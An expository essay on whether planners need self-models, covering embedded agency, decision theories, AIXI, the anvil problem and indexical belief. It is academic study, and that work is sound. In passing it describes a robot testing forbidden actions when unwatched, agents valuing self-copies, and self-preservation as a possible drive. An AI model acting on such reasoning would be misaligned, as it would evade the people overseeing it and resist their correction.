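# Theories of identity for artificial agents: does a planner need a model of itself?

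## Planners, self-models and theories of identity

A theory of identity for an artificial agent is a rule that determines which things, now or later, the agent counts as itself. People seldom have to state such a rule, because each person has one body, in one place, and no copies. A program can run on many machines at once, move between them, stop and restart, and interact with other programs that predict it. Researchers in decision theory, robotics and agent foundations (the theoretical study of how a reasoner inside the world could work) have therefore asked whether a planner must hold beliefs about what it is, and what could make those beliefs correct.

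A planner is a system that chooses among actions by comparing their predicted results. A self-model is any part of a planner's internal representation that is about its own body, program, abilities or future actions. Neither definition involves consciousness, so a line in a configuration file that gives a robot's width is a small self-model whether or not the robot feels anything. *Does robust agency require a self*, an essay that defends the self as a practical rather than metaphysical distinction, also leaves consciousness out, on the grounds that it has no bearing on what an AI system can do.

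### A robot at a junction

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel and can take either of two corridors. The long corridor always takes five minutes. The short one takes two, but on three days in ten a crate blocks its far end, and the robot has to drive back and take the long corridor, which makes the whole trip nine minutes. The robot earns ten points for the delivery, minus one point for each minute it takes.

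The points are the reward. The facts about minutes and crates make up the world model, the planner's representation of how its surroundings behave. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation, within a bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state or history, such as "at the junction, take the short corridor". Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + …]. The short corridor has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 and the long one has 5, so the robot takes the short one.

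Planning goes from a world model and a goal to a policy. Richens and colleagues proved a result in another direction. If an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy alone determines an approximate world model, and the errors shrink as the agent copes with longer chains of sub-goals. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely. Within those limits a competent agent has a world model whether or not anybody built one in. But what the proof recovers is the behaviour of the environment, and it leaves open whether the agent needs any representation of itself. The junction gives some reason for doubt, since the robot chose well from a list of facts about corridors. (The robot is in there implicitly. "Two minutes" depends on its speed, and slower wheels would change the figure. An engineer can still record the change as a fact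 about the corridor.)

### Alexei and Emmy

Whether such a list is enough depends on whether the planner is outside its world or part of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the two cases with two characters.

A dualistic agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. For example, Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. Because he has no other contact with the game, he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, and the only thing he may not know is which game he is playing. He handles that by considering every possible game and ruling out those inconsistent with what he sees. He never has to think about himself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised and uncomputable planner, is the formal version of such an agent.

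Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is a physical part of the world she reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways she differs from Alexei. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. To choose an action, Alexei can compare the outputs that different inputs would give. Emmy's action is itself part of the world, and only one action ever happens, so it is unclear what she is doing when she ranks it against the others.

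Every real robot is physically embedded in its environment, like Emmy. "Dualistic" and "embedded" are two ways of modelling it, and the practical issue is what the simpler, dualistic model leaves out. In a simulator, the delivery robot can be dualistic, like Alexei, because the simulated building contains corridors and a crate but not the computer running the planner. In the warehouse, the computer is mounted on the chassis, the crate can fall on it, and another robot with the same software may pull up beside the robot. Much of the time, none of this affects the delivery. When it does, even the expected utility of an action is no longer straightforward to calculate, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*.

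### Four questions under one name

Once the planner is part of the scene, "does it need a self-model?" can mean at least four things, and arguments often shift from one to another. *Does robust agency require a self* is an example. Its thesis concerns an agent that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, but part of its evidence is that language models are improving on tests of whether they know what they are. By the end, it suggests that future systems may have self-preservation as their main drive. A system could have any one of these properties without the others.

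Suppose the robot steers by an overhead camera, and the picture shows two identical machines, one by the door and one by the shelves. The world model may predict perfectly what happens if either machine moves forward, but the robot cannot act sensibly until it links its motor commands to one of the two machines in the picture. Researchers call this link a bridge hypothesis. The robot's body also matters because it can break. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an embodied agent's world model must represent the agent as a subsystem of the world and predict whether that subsystem will remain able to gather information, exert control and recover from disturbances. If the floor of the short corridor is wet, the forecast that the machine by the shelves will short-circuit is especially important to the plan when that machine carries the planner.

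A robot can know exactly which body it moves and still face the question of which program it is. Suppose a second robot with the same software reaches the junction at the same moment with its own parcel, and the short corridor is wide enough for only one. If both enter, they jam and neither scores. If the first robot treats the other's move as a fixed fact about the world and gives probability q to its choosing the short corridor, then taking the short corridor itself is worth 5.9 × (1 − q), which beats 5 as long as q is below about 0.15. So it takes the short corridor if it is confident enough that the other will take the long one. The other robot runs the same calculation, and they jam. If the robot instead regards the choice as the output of a program that both machines are running, it compares only two results, zero points each or five each, and takes the long corridor. Demski and Garrabrant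 make the same point about two copies of Emmy, who thinks she controls both copies or just one depending on how she draws the boundary around "yourself".

The robot's choice can also depend on whether it counts a future machine as itself. Suppose the robot will be scrapped tonight whatever it does. For the next three minutes, a technician at the entrance to the long corridor is ready to copy its software and memory into a new chassis, and the new machine will earn twenty points from later deliveries. If the robot maximises its own future reward, the long corridor is worth 25 points if the new machine counts as itself and 5 if it does not, compared with 5.9 for the alternative. Both calculations use the same physical predictions. A robot rewarded for parcels delivered by any machine would not need to decide whether the new machine is itself.

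Finally, a planner may need self-prediction, which means assigning probabilities to its own future actions. Suppose the short corridor ends in a ramp, beyond the spot where the crate sometimes stands, and the logs show that half the time the robot stops at the ramp and waits three minutes for the lift. The value of the short corridor then falls to 0.7 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) + 0.3 × 1 = 4.85, which makes the long corridor the better choice. A planner that assumes it will always take the best available action later still calculates 5.9 and wrongly chooses the short corridor.

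Self-prediction is easy to confuse with world modelling because both use the same history of actions and observations. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish them by what each model predicts. A model of the environment predicts future observations given any future actions. A model of the agent predicts future actions given any future observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that the two produce together. A model that suffices for one of these tasks need not suffice for another. In their example, the environment hides a single bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, another holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. Predicting the results of arbitrarily long runs of holding requires infinitely many distinct belief states. But when the environment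 is coupled to a simple controller that never holds more than twice in a row, a finite joint model can predict all their actions and observations.

An agent that knows its own habits can use a smaller model. But a planner also has to compare actions it will never take, which the smaller model doesn't cover. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless builds agents that jointly predict their own actions and inputs, because this makes an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment depend on each other. The agent can then use what it learns about its own behaviour to predict other agents.

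### Three decision theories

The two robots at the junction did not dispute the facts, but they lacked a rule for what to hold fixed while imagining a different choice. Three such rules recur in the literature, and Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how they differ. A being with an excellent record of predicting choices sets out two boxes and leaves. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The player may then take the opaque box or both.

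Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In Newcomb's problem, the $1 million is either already in the box or not, and the player's choice cannot change that, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one in either case.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything the act is correlated with. By this reasoning, as Oesterheld and Conitzer lay it out, a player who takes one box can expect about $1,000,000, and a player who takes both little more than $1,000. With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, the exact expectations are $990,000 and $11,000.

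Updateless decision theory tells an agent to choose the policy that looks best before any observation, on the assumption that its choice determines what every instance of its program does. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that receives an input X and must return an output. S evaluates each possible output by what would follow in every program that calls S on X. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor runs the player's program or anything logically equivalent to it, the answer "one box" determines both the prediction and the act, so the updateless player takes one box. Evidential decision theory also recommends one box, but the two theories recommend different choices if the second box is also transparent. An evidential player who can see the million takes both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 would give no further evidence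 that the million is there. The updateless player still takes one, because the predictor fills the box for players with that policy.

The three theories agree for Alexei, since nothing in his game predicts or resembles him. They differ for Emmy, and the updateless rule in particular can't be applied without an answer to "which program am I?" In *What program are you*, an online discussion that the economist Robin Hanson opened, one participant remarked that a normative theory of how agents should act will then require a normative theory of identity. A reply argued that causal decision theory also relies on a prior view of who is choosing, because a player in a two-person game could identify with both players and choose among four pairs of moves instead of between two moves. This seems right, since the causal theory takes the list of options as given, and that list depends on who is assumed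 to be choosing.

### What would justify a belief about oneself

"I am the machine by the shelves" and "I am both robots" might deserve acceptance for either of two reasons.

One possibility is that the belief follows from a correct physical theory. That would require a stated rule that lets someone with a complete physical description of the warehouse and no stake in the deliveries find the planner. The rule could not use words like "here" or "me", different people applying it would have to agree, and it would have to be possible for the planner to be wrong. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Naturalized induction*, doubts that programs can meet this standard. He suspects that no statement of the form "this physical process implements that algorithm" is objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test one. His doubt is weaker for bodies, because an engineer can trace the wire from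 a given computer to a given wheel.

The other reason is that agents that hold the belief do better. Showing this requires a measure of "better", a range of situations, and a comparison between agents that differ only in the belief. The robots that treat their choice as a joint one earn ten points between them, and the pair that jams earns none. People argue against causal decision theory in the same way, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that its followers tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money. It is hard to find a measure that does not assume the answer. We cannot use "points earned by the robot" to decide whether the technician's copy is the robot, because the total depends on whether we include the copy's twenty points. The warehouse owner can count parcels and get a definite result, but then the owner's purposes justify the belief.

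Daniel Dennett's account of agency has something of both. To take what he calls the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict its behaviour from those. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) reads Dennett as holding that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that how well a given observer can predict the system by treating it as one is an objective matter. This account judges a description by how accurately it predicts, which is not the same as how much reward it helps the system earn. On the most predictive description, the delivery robot balks at the ramp half the time. A robot that believes this will take the long corridor and get no practice on ramps, while a robot that wrongly expects to drive straight down might learn to do it.

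## How a planner can work with no model of itself

The strongest evidence that a planner can do without a self-model is AIXI, because Hutter defined it completely and it does not appear in any of the worlds it considers. AIXI works in numbered cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing the action in one line:

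aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over, and the rule is easiest to read from the right. Here q is a computer program that might be the environment, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. When U runs q with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input, it outputs observations (o) and rewards (r). The last Σ adds up the weights of only those programs whose output matches what AIXI has seen so far, followed by one possible future. Each program's weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle, k, to the final one, m, which the designer fixes in advance. Each of the other Σ signs averages over what the environment might return, and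 each max selects the best action. The Σ and max signs alternate because AIXI will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum, and AIXI outputs that action as aₖ.

Suppose the delivery robot follows this rule and has two deliveries left, so m = 2. For simplicity, there are only two candidate programs, each 20 bits long. In Open, the short corridor is always clear, and taking it earns 8 points per delivery. In Blocked, a crate always stands in the short corridor, and taking it earns only 1 point. Taking the long corridor earns 5 points in both. The programs have equal weight, so each has probability one half.

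If the robot takes the long corridor first, it earns 5 points and learns nothing, because both programs output the same thing. For the second delivery, the long corridor is worth 5 points and the short one an expected 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so the robot takes the long one again and ends with 10. If it takes the short corridor first, a reward of 8 rules out Blocked, and the robot takes the short corridor again for a total of 16. A reward of 1 rules out Open, and the robot switches to the long corridor for a total of 6. The average of these totals is 11, so AIXI starts with the short corridor even though it is the worse choice for a single delivery. If Blocked were one bit shorter, it would have twice the weight of Open. The expected total from starting with the short corridor would then be (16 + 2 × 6) / 3 ≈ 9.3, and the robot would take the long corridor both times.

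### What the channels supply

The robot explored, learned and planned ahead with two programs that describe corridors and points but not a robot. It could do so because the fixed channels supply what a self-model would otherwise have to. AIXI does not need to find out which machine its commands move, because every candidate program receives the actions at the same input. It does not need to decide which future machine counts as itself, because it adds up whatever arrives on the reward channel until cycle m. It does not need to predict its own later actions either, because the later max signs already build in the assumption that it will choose the best ones. (*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, which learns to predict them instead.) Nor does AIXI try to identify which program it is. If a copy of AIXI is in the next corridor, the copy's moves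 are part of the environment's output.

AIXI can still learn about its body. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose actions control its motors and whose observations include camera images. When an arm comes into view, the shortest program that predicts the images will probably describe an arm that moves in response to certain actions. That description is a small self-model, but AIXI learns it the same way it learns about objects such as doors, and AIXI's design does not depend on having one. Hutter leaves open whether AIXI could also model aspects of its own algorithm.

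Game-playing programs are also given their possible actions. Aslanides and Everitt explain in *AIXI Tutorial* that Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only the more promising lines of play, can approximate AIXI's alternating max and Σ. Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. It has the rules built in, so it can list the legal moves in any position and work out where each one leads. No legal move in chess can turn off the computer running the program. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns to predict the consequences of its moves, but its programmers still define the set of possible moves, and the game software supplies the legal ones in the current position. Hutter describes an approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. It was given a set of actions and had to learn what they did.

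### What a competent agent has to know

Board games are narrow, and an agent with many different goals might need to know more about itself. The theorem of Richens and colleagues identifies something that every agent with a wide enough range of goals must know. They assume that the environment is finite and fully observed, that its transition probabilities never change, that the agent has at least two actions and does not randomise, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. They also assume the agent is competent enough that, for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

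The proof shows how to extract the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose the short corridor is clear on 70% of trips. An observer asks the robot to make ten trips through it and aim for one of two results: at most k clear trips, or more than k. The robot's first action, such as turning left or right, shows which result it is aiming for. A perfect robot aims for the more likely one. When k is 6, it chooses "more than six" (65% likely), and when k is 7, it chooses "at most seven" (62% likely). Because the robot switches at seven out of ten, the observer can infer that it is acting on a probability of about 0.7. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to n = 100 sub-goals, that is about 0.07.

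Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

None of this requires a model of the agent. If the states include the robot's position or battery level, the recovered model will cover them, but it contains nothing about what selects the action. The theorem is therefore compatible with a planner like AIXI. It is less informative about robots that can break, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent destruction. The error bound also allows a competent agent to make large relative errors about very rare events.

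*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. An agent's choices can therefore reveal the hidden transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals concern the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. AIXI's goal concerns only observations, since its rewards arrive as input, so AIXI has a reason to model its own hardware only as far as the hardware affects that input.

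### A universal agent with no world model

Researchers call an agent "universal" if they can prove that it does well across a very broad class of environments. Until recently, every universal agent they had shown to be optimal used an explicit world model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, a universal agent that does not use one. AIQI predicts the return of each available action without ever simulating what the environment will do. The return is the total reward AIQI will receive over a fixed number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less. Each prediction is a weighted average over many candidate return-predictors, and AIQI adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the actual returns. Because each return takes many steps to observe, AIQI records returns in its history only at intervals. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted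 return, but with a small probability τ it picks one at random.

Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected return eventually stays within any margin, chosen in advance, of the best achievable return, with probability 1. The result requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the candidate predictors include the correct one. It also applies only when AIQI learns from its own behaviour. If AIQI learns from another agent's records, it estimates how well each action turns out when that agent chooses the later actions, and it may never find the best policy. In such cases, AIXI finds the best policy whenever any agent could.

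Richens and colleagues' conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents seems to contradict this result, but their theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals on request, while AIQI maximises one reward signal. The two papers also use "model" differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues showed that the policy contains the information a model would hold, and Kim and Lee showed that an agent does not need a separate component to hold it.

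AIQI has no world model, but AIXI is a better example of a planner without a self-model. AIQI predicts the return from each action, which depends on what it does afterwards, so its predictions are partly about its own behaviour. If the delivery robot stops at the ramp half the time, AIQI would learn from its records that the short corridor is worth 4.85 points, a figure that already includes the stopping. The grain-of-truth condition is hard to satisfy for the same reason, since the correct predictor depends on AIQI's policy, and the policy depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. They note that AIXI does not have this difficulty.

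### The anvil

So far we have assumed that the robot's actions can't damage its computer. Now suppose the robot can pull a lever that drops an anvil on the computer. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) builds on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky to explain why AIXI might pull the lever.

AIXI evaluates the lever by running each candidate program with "pull" as the next action. A program can describe the computer in detail and correctly predict that the anvil will flatten it. But no candidate program can contain AIXI, because the candidates are computable and AIXI is not. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps. AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps, too many for it to be one of its own candidates. In both cases, no hypothesis connects the flattened computer with the process that chooses the actions. After "pull",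 the formula still maximizes over the actions in every later cycle up to m, as if an undamaged agent with all its memories will be choosing them.

The anvil can therefore affect the decision only through the rewards that AIXI predicts will follow it. Those predictions come from programs that fit a past in which nothing destroyed the computer. Bensinger suggests that if AIXI has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has learned that its camera lens gets gritty, it might expect a clearer view once the camera is smashed.

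Suppose the clearer view is worth 2 points, and the robot would otherwise earn another 1,000. Suppose also that in the shortest program that fits the past, rewards continue as usual after the anvil falls. A program in which they stop is ten bits longer because it needs an exception, so it has 1/1,024 as much weight. Pulling the lever then has an expected gain of about 2 points and an expected loss of about 1, so AIXI pulls it.

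This calculation assumes that the program in which the rewards stop is the longer one. In the comments on Bensinger's essay, a reader called Cyan argues that it is the shorter one. If the computer obeys the same physics as everything else, the program needs no exception to account for its destruction, whereas a program in which the robot's experience survives the anvil must treat one lump of matter as special. Another reader, itaibn0, replies that every candidate program already treats that lump as special, because it has to specify where the actions go in and where the observations come out. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show which program is shorter. A program that reads AIXI's observations off a camera must do something when the camera no longer exists, and the past data don't determine what.

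Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on the problem, raises a different objection in the same discussion. He argues that AIXI may sometimes expect its observations to stop, because some candidate programs eventually run forever without producing more output, and such a program could be the most plausible one. Bensinger had already answered a similar point by saying that a program that halts describes everything ending, whereas an anvil leaves a world that continues without the agent. The distinction matters to the warehouse owner, who wants some other machine to deliver the parcels. But an agent that counts only its own rewards, and treats the end of its input as zero reward, would avoid the anvil under either description if it gave that description enough weight. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter set out to state the alleged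 failures precisely and prove that they occur, focusing on a variant of AIXI that models its actions and inputs together.

### Learning caution before it is too late

Perhaps AIXI could learn to give "the rewards stop" enough weight before it reaches the lever. Wyeth reports that Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, because an agent that uses its camera to watch itself act will form a model of its hardware. Engineers could help by damaging the robot slightly. In Bensinger's dialogue, the character who defends AIXI proposes holding a magnet to one of the robot's fuses so that it can see its right arm slow down. Fox's *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that changing AIXI's definition might also solve the problem in practice. The changed agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step. If engineers have interfered with its circuits, it can see that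 its body did something else and learn that physical interference spoils its actions.

Another possibility is to train the robot with a reward that, as Hutter suggests, depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body, and partly on a teacher. He thinks that without a teacher at first, the robot would run out of battery. He leaves open whether it can learn self-preservation or needs some of it built in.

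These methods should work for harms that come in degrees. If the robot's motors lose 10% of their power at 60 degrees, 20% at 70 and 30% at 80, a short program that fits those figures will also predict serious losses near a furnace. The robot will keep away from the furnace without needing a concept of death.

Other harms happen all at once. Suppose the computer cannot run without a certain fuse. Engineers can't blow the fuse partially. They can switch off the power for an hour and restore it, but the robot records nothing during that hour, so the next entry in its history directly follows the last one before the cut. However often they repeat this, every power cut in the robot's records is followed by more experience, and the robot can never observe that a cut is permanent.

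A teacher could still punish the robot whenever it reaches for the fuse. Bensinger sees several problems with this. The robot learns to avoid what its teachers recognise as dangerous, which may not include an unfamiliar hazard. It may also notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and test the forbidden action when nobody is watching. And some jobs leave no safe margin. A teacher can keep a robot away from cliffs by punishing it for going near them, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal.

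AIQI is no safer, because it never stops choosing actions at random. If it has ten actions, one of them pulls the lever, and τ is 1%, it pulls the lever by chance about once in a thousand steps. The chance that it has done so within a thousand steps is 63%. Its guarantee still holds afterward, because the guarantee compares AIQI's expected return with the best it could still achieve, and both are zero once the robot is crushed.

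The best evidence about a harm that can happen only once comes from accidents to others. In the comments on Bensinger's essay, a reader called cromulented doubts that AIXI could use such evidence, because the destruction of an identical machine would be only a new input to the survivor. Another reader, matheist, replies by imagining several AIXItl machines in a room with mirrors, each able to read the others' inputs. The shortest program that explains both the other machines and an observer's own experience might model them all in the same way. The observer could then learn from the garbled record of a machine hit by an anvil. That record is still only an input, and it is a warning only if the observer's world model puts the observer in the same class as the machine that was hit, which means the world model contains a self-model. AIXI would need a self-model to learn about a harm of this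 kind from others' accidents, and it might acquire one by ordinary learning.

A planner can leave itself out of its world model as long as its channels are given, stable and undamaged. A chess program meets this condition because technicians look after its server and no move on the board can affect the server. The warehouse robot meets it only while the cables to its wheels stay where the engineers put them and nothing heavy falls on its computer, but the robot's own actions can move the cables or make something fall.

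## Why a full description of the world does not say which part is the agent

If the engineers never told the warehouse robot where its cables lead, it has only the overhead picture of two identical machines, which does not show which one its commands will move.

The smallest self-model that would help is a pointer, a record of which sensors and motors on the map belong to the planner. The pointer carries one bit of information if the map shows two machines, and about ten bits if it shows a thousand. A more detailed map does not help, because it could show the position of every screw in every machine without showing which machine the planner is about to move.

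Two readers discussed this pointer in the comments on Kaj Sotala's *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity* (2013). Giles imagined a designer adding a model-based planner to a reinforcement learner, a system that adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Giles argued that the model would have to tag one of its objects as "self", because otherwise the reinforcement part would have trouble specifying what the planning part should optimise for. Sotala replied that he had been trying to make this point in the post. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, thought that a purely model-based agent would need the tag as well. A system with sensors and actuators (parts such as motors that act on the world) has to match them to sensors and actuators in its third-person model. An agent that knew every physical fact about the universe would still need to know "which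 bit is you".

Demski's argument covers more planners than Giles's. Giles's tag identifies whose reward counts, so a robot that values parcel deliveries by any machine could do without the tag. That robot would still have to know which wheels turn when it sends a command.

### Cai and the nine tiles

An agent can form a hypothesis about how its channels match the world, and test it. Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four and has to predict the next group. So far Cai has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta.

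Cai assumes that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles whose states change by fixed local rules. The grid is three tiles by three, each tile is white, black or grey, and Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the centre. Tiles do not affect their diagonal neighbours, so anything Cai perceives must come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. It guesses that each group of colours gives the states of those four tiles in that order.

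A theory of the tiles predicts shades, but Cai receives colours, so Cai needs a bridge hypothesis to compare the two. Bensinger gives two complete theories that fit everything Cai has seen but make different predictions about what it will see later. In Hypothesis A, the bridge is simple: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The physics is more complicated, because neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades except when a tile is pinned between certain neighbours. Hypothesis B drops these exceptions but needs a more complicated bridge to fit the data, in which a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

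A and B differ in both their physics and their bridges. To isolate the bridge, suppose Cai already knows the physics. At every step, each shade on the eight outer tiles moves one place clockwise. One outer tile is grey and the other seven are white. Under the plain bridge, grey always looks magenta. Under the northern bridge, grey looks cyan to the north and magenta everywhere else. Cai now sees magenta to the west, so both hypotheses put the grey shade there. Both predict that it will move to the north-west corner, where Cai cannot see it, and then to the tile directly north, where the plain bridge predicts magenta and the northern bridge predicts cyan.

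Suppose the northern exception takes three extra bits to describe. If each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, as in AIXI, the plain bridge starts out eight times as probable as the northern one. Suppose also that the northern sensor is right nine times in ten, and that its errors are split evenly between the two wrong colours. Cyan then has a probability of 0.05 under the plain bridge and 0.9 under the northern bridge. If Cai sees cyan, the odds on the plain bridge fall by a factor of 18, from 8:1 to 4:9, which gives the northern bridge a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. Eight steps later the grey shade returns to the north, and a second cyan raises that probability to about 98%. Between these two sightings Cai learns nothing about which bridge is correct, because both hypotheses make the same predictions for all the other inputs.

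Cai could also keep the plain bridge and change its theory of the physics. If grey tiles turned black whenever they were directly north of the centre, and turned grey again when they left, Cai would receive the same colours. Only simplicity can decide between these two accounts, and Bensinger warns against simplifying the physics or the bridge at the expense of the other. An agent that tolerates any bridge, however complicated, could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom separately linked to some complex experience. If the agent instead insists on the simplest possible bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations.

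Bridges can also connect an agent to its own hardware. Bensinger imagines an AI that examines its transistors under a microscope and finds that each has either a positive or a negative voltage. It still needs a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data.

Engineers might want to make the correct bridge an axiom, so that the agent never doubts it. Bensinger objects that the engineers are not certain how the agent's inputs arise from physics, and that the hardware may change. In the example, making the plain bridge an axiom gives the northern bridge a probability of zero, which no number of cyans can raise. Cai would have to accept that tiles turn black in the north. If the warehouse robot also had a fixed bridge and a technician crossed its steering cables, it would have to conclude that "turn left" now makes machines turn right. It might then expect the machine by the door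 to turn the wrong way too.

In the comments, a reader called cousin_it describes an updateless agent that has no explicit bridge but has an exact description of its own program. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if this program responds to inputs in such a way, the world will behave in such a way". In the course of a proof, it would find the circuits that run the program, along with any copies. This replaces the pointer with a far larger self-model and requires a way to find a program in a physical model, for which researchers have proposed formal methods. As cousin_it acknowledges, the designers would also have to state the agent's goal in terms of fundamental physics, and nobody knows how to describe even a paperclip at that level.

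### The shopper and the two gods

Philosophers had already found the same gap in human belief. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart. His argument runs as follows:

1. A change in Perry's beliefs explains why he stopped.
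2. If A is a name or description of Perry, the belief "A is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am A".
3. On the traditional account, what a person believes is a proposition, which is true or false for everyone alike and contains no element like "I".
4. The traditional account therefore cannot identify the change that explains why he stopped.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Perry defends with a variation on the story. Suppose there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle and he sees the messy shopper in them without recognising himself. He now believes that the man in the mirror, who is in fact John Perry, is making a mess, but he pushes his cart faster instead of stopping. The word "now" works the same way. A professor who believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it is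 starting now.

Perry's solution is to distinguish the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different person.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, reached a similar conclusion by considering knowledge instead of action. He imagines two gods who live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows exactly which possible world he lives in, but neither knows which of the two gods he is. Lewis takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so each god already knows every true proposition. If such a case is possible, a god who found out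 that he was the one with the manna would still learn something. Lewis concludes that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions.

He suggests treating every belief as one that ascribes a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does, while someone who believes they live on the tallest mountain ascribes to themselves a property that only some inhabitants of the same world have. For a planner, this means assigning probabilities to pairs of a possible world and a position in it. The gods are certain which world they are in and have to divide their confidence between two positions.

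However, if one of the gods were aware of pausing to rest and saw that the manna had stopped, he would know who he was. Lewis suggests that they might be ignorant because each has an equally perfect view of every part of the world, but they must also lack any private awareness of what they are doing. Real agents are more like Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom Lewis borrows from Perry. Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. He cannot work out who he is from the books alone, but he can also see what is in front of him. If he learns from the books that exactly one person has that view, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on the sixth floor, he can work out who and where he is. Cai escapes its ignorance in the same way, by comparing a theory of the whole grid with its own inputs.

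The two arguments show that a complete map leaves out which part of the world is the agent, but they do not show that a builder has to supply this information as a symbol, let alone one that refers to a self.

### An "I" that may refer to nothing

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) ask, as designers, which robots would need words like "I", "here" and "now" in order to reason. Some need very little. A program that chooses chess moves by reasoning must represent the order of positions, but it knows of only one board, so it has no use for "here". A robot that works in a single, well-understood environment can use a built-in description of itself, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", as long as its perceptual system automatically locates objects relative to whatever fits that description.

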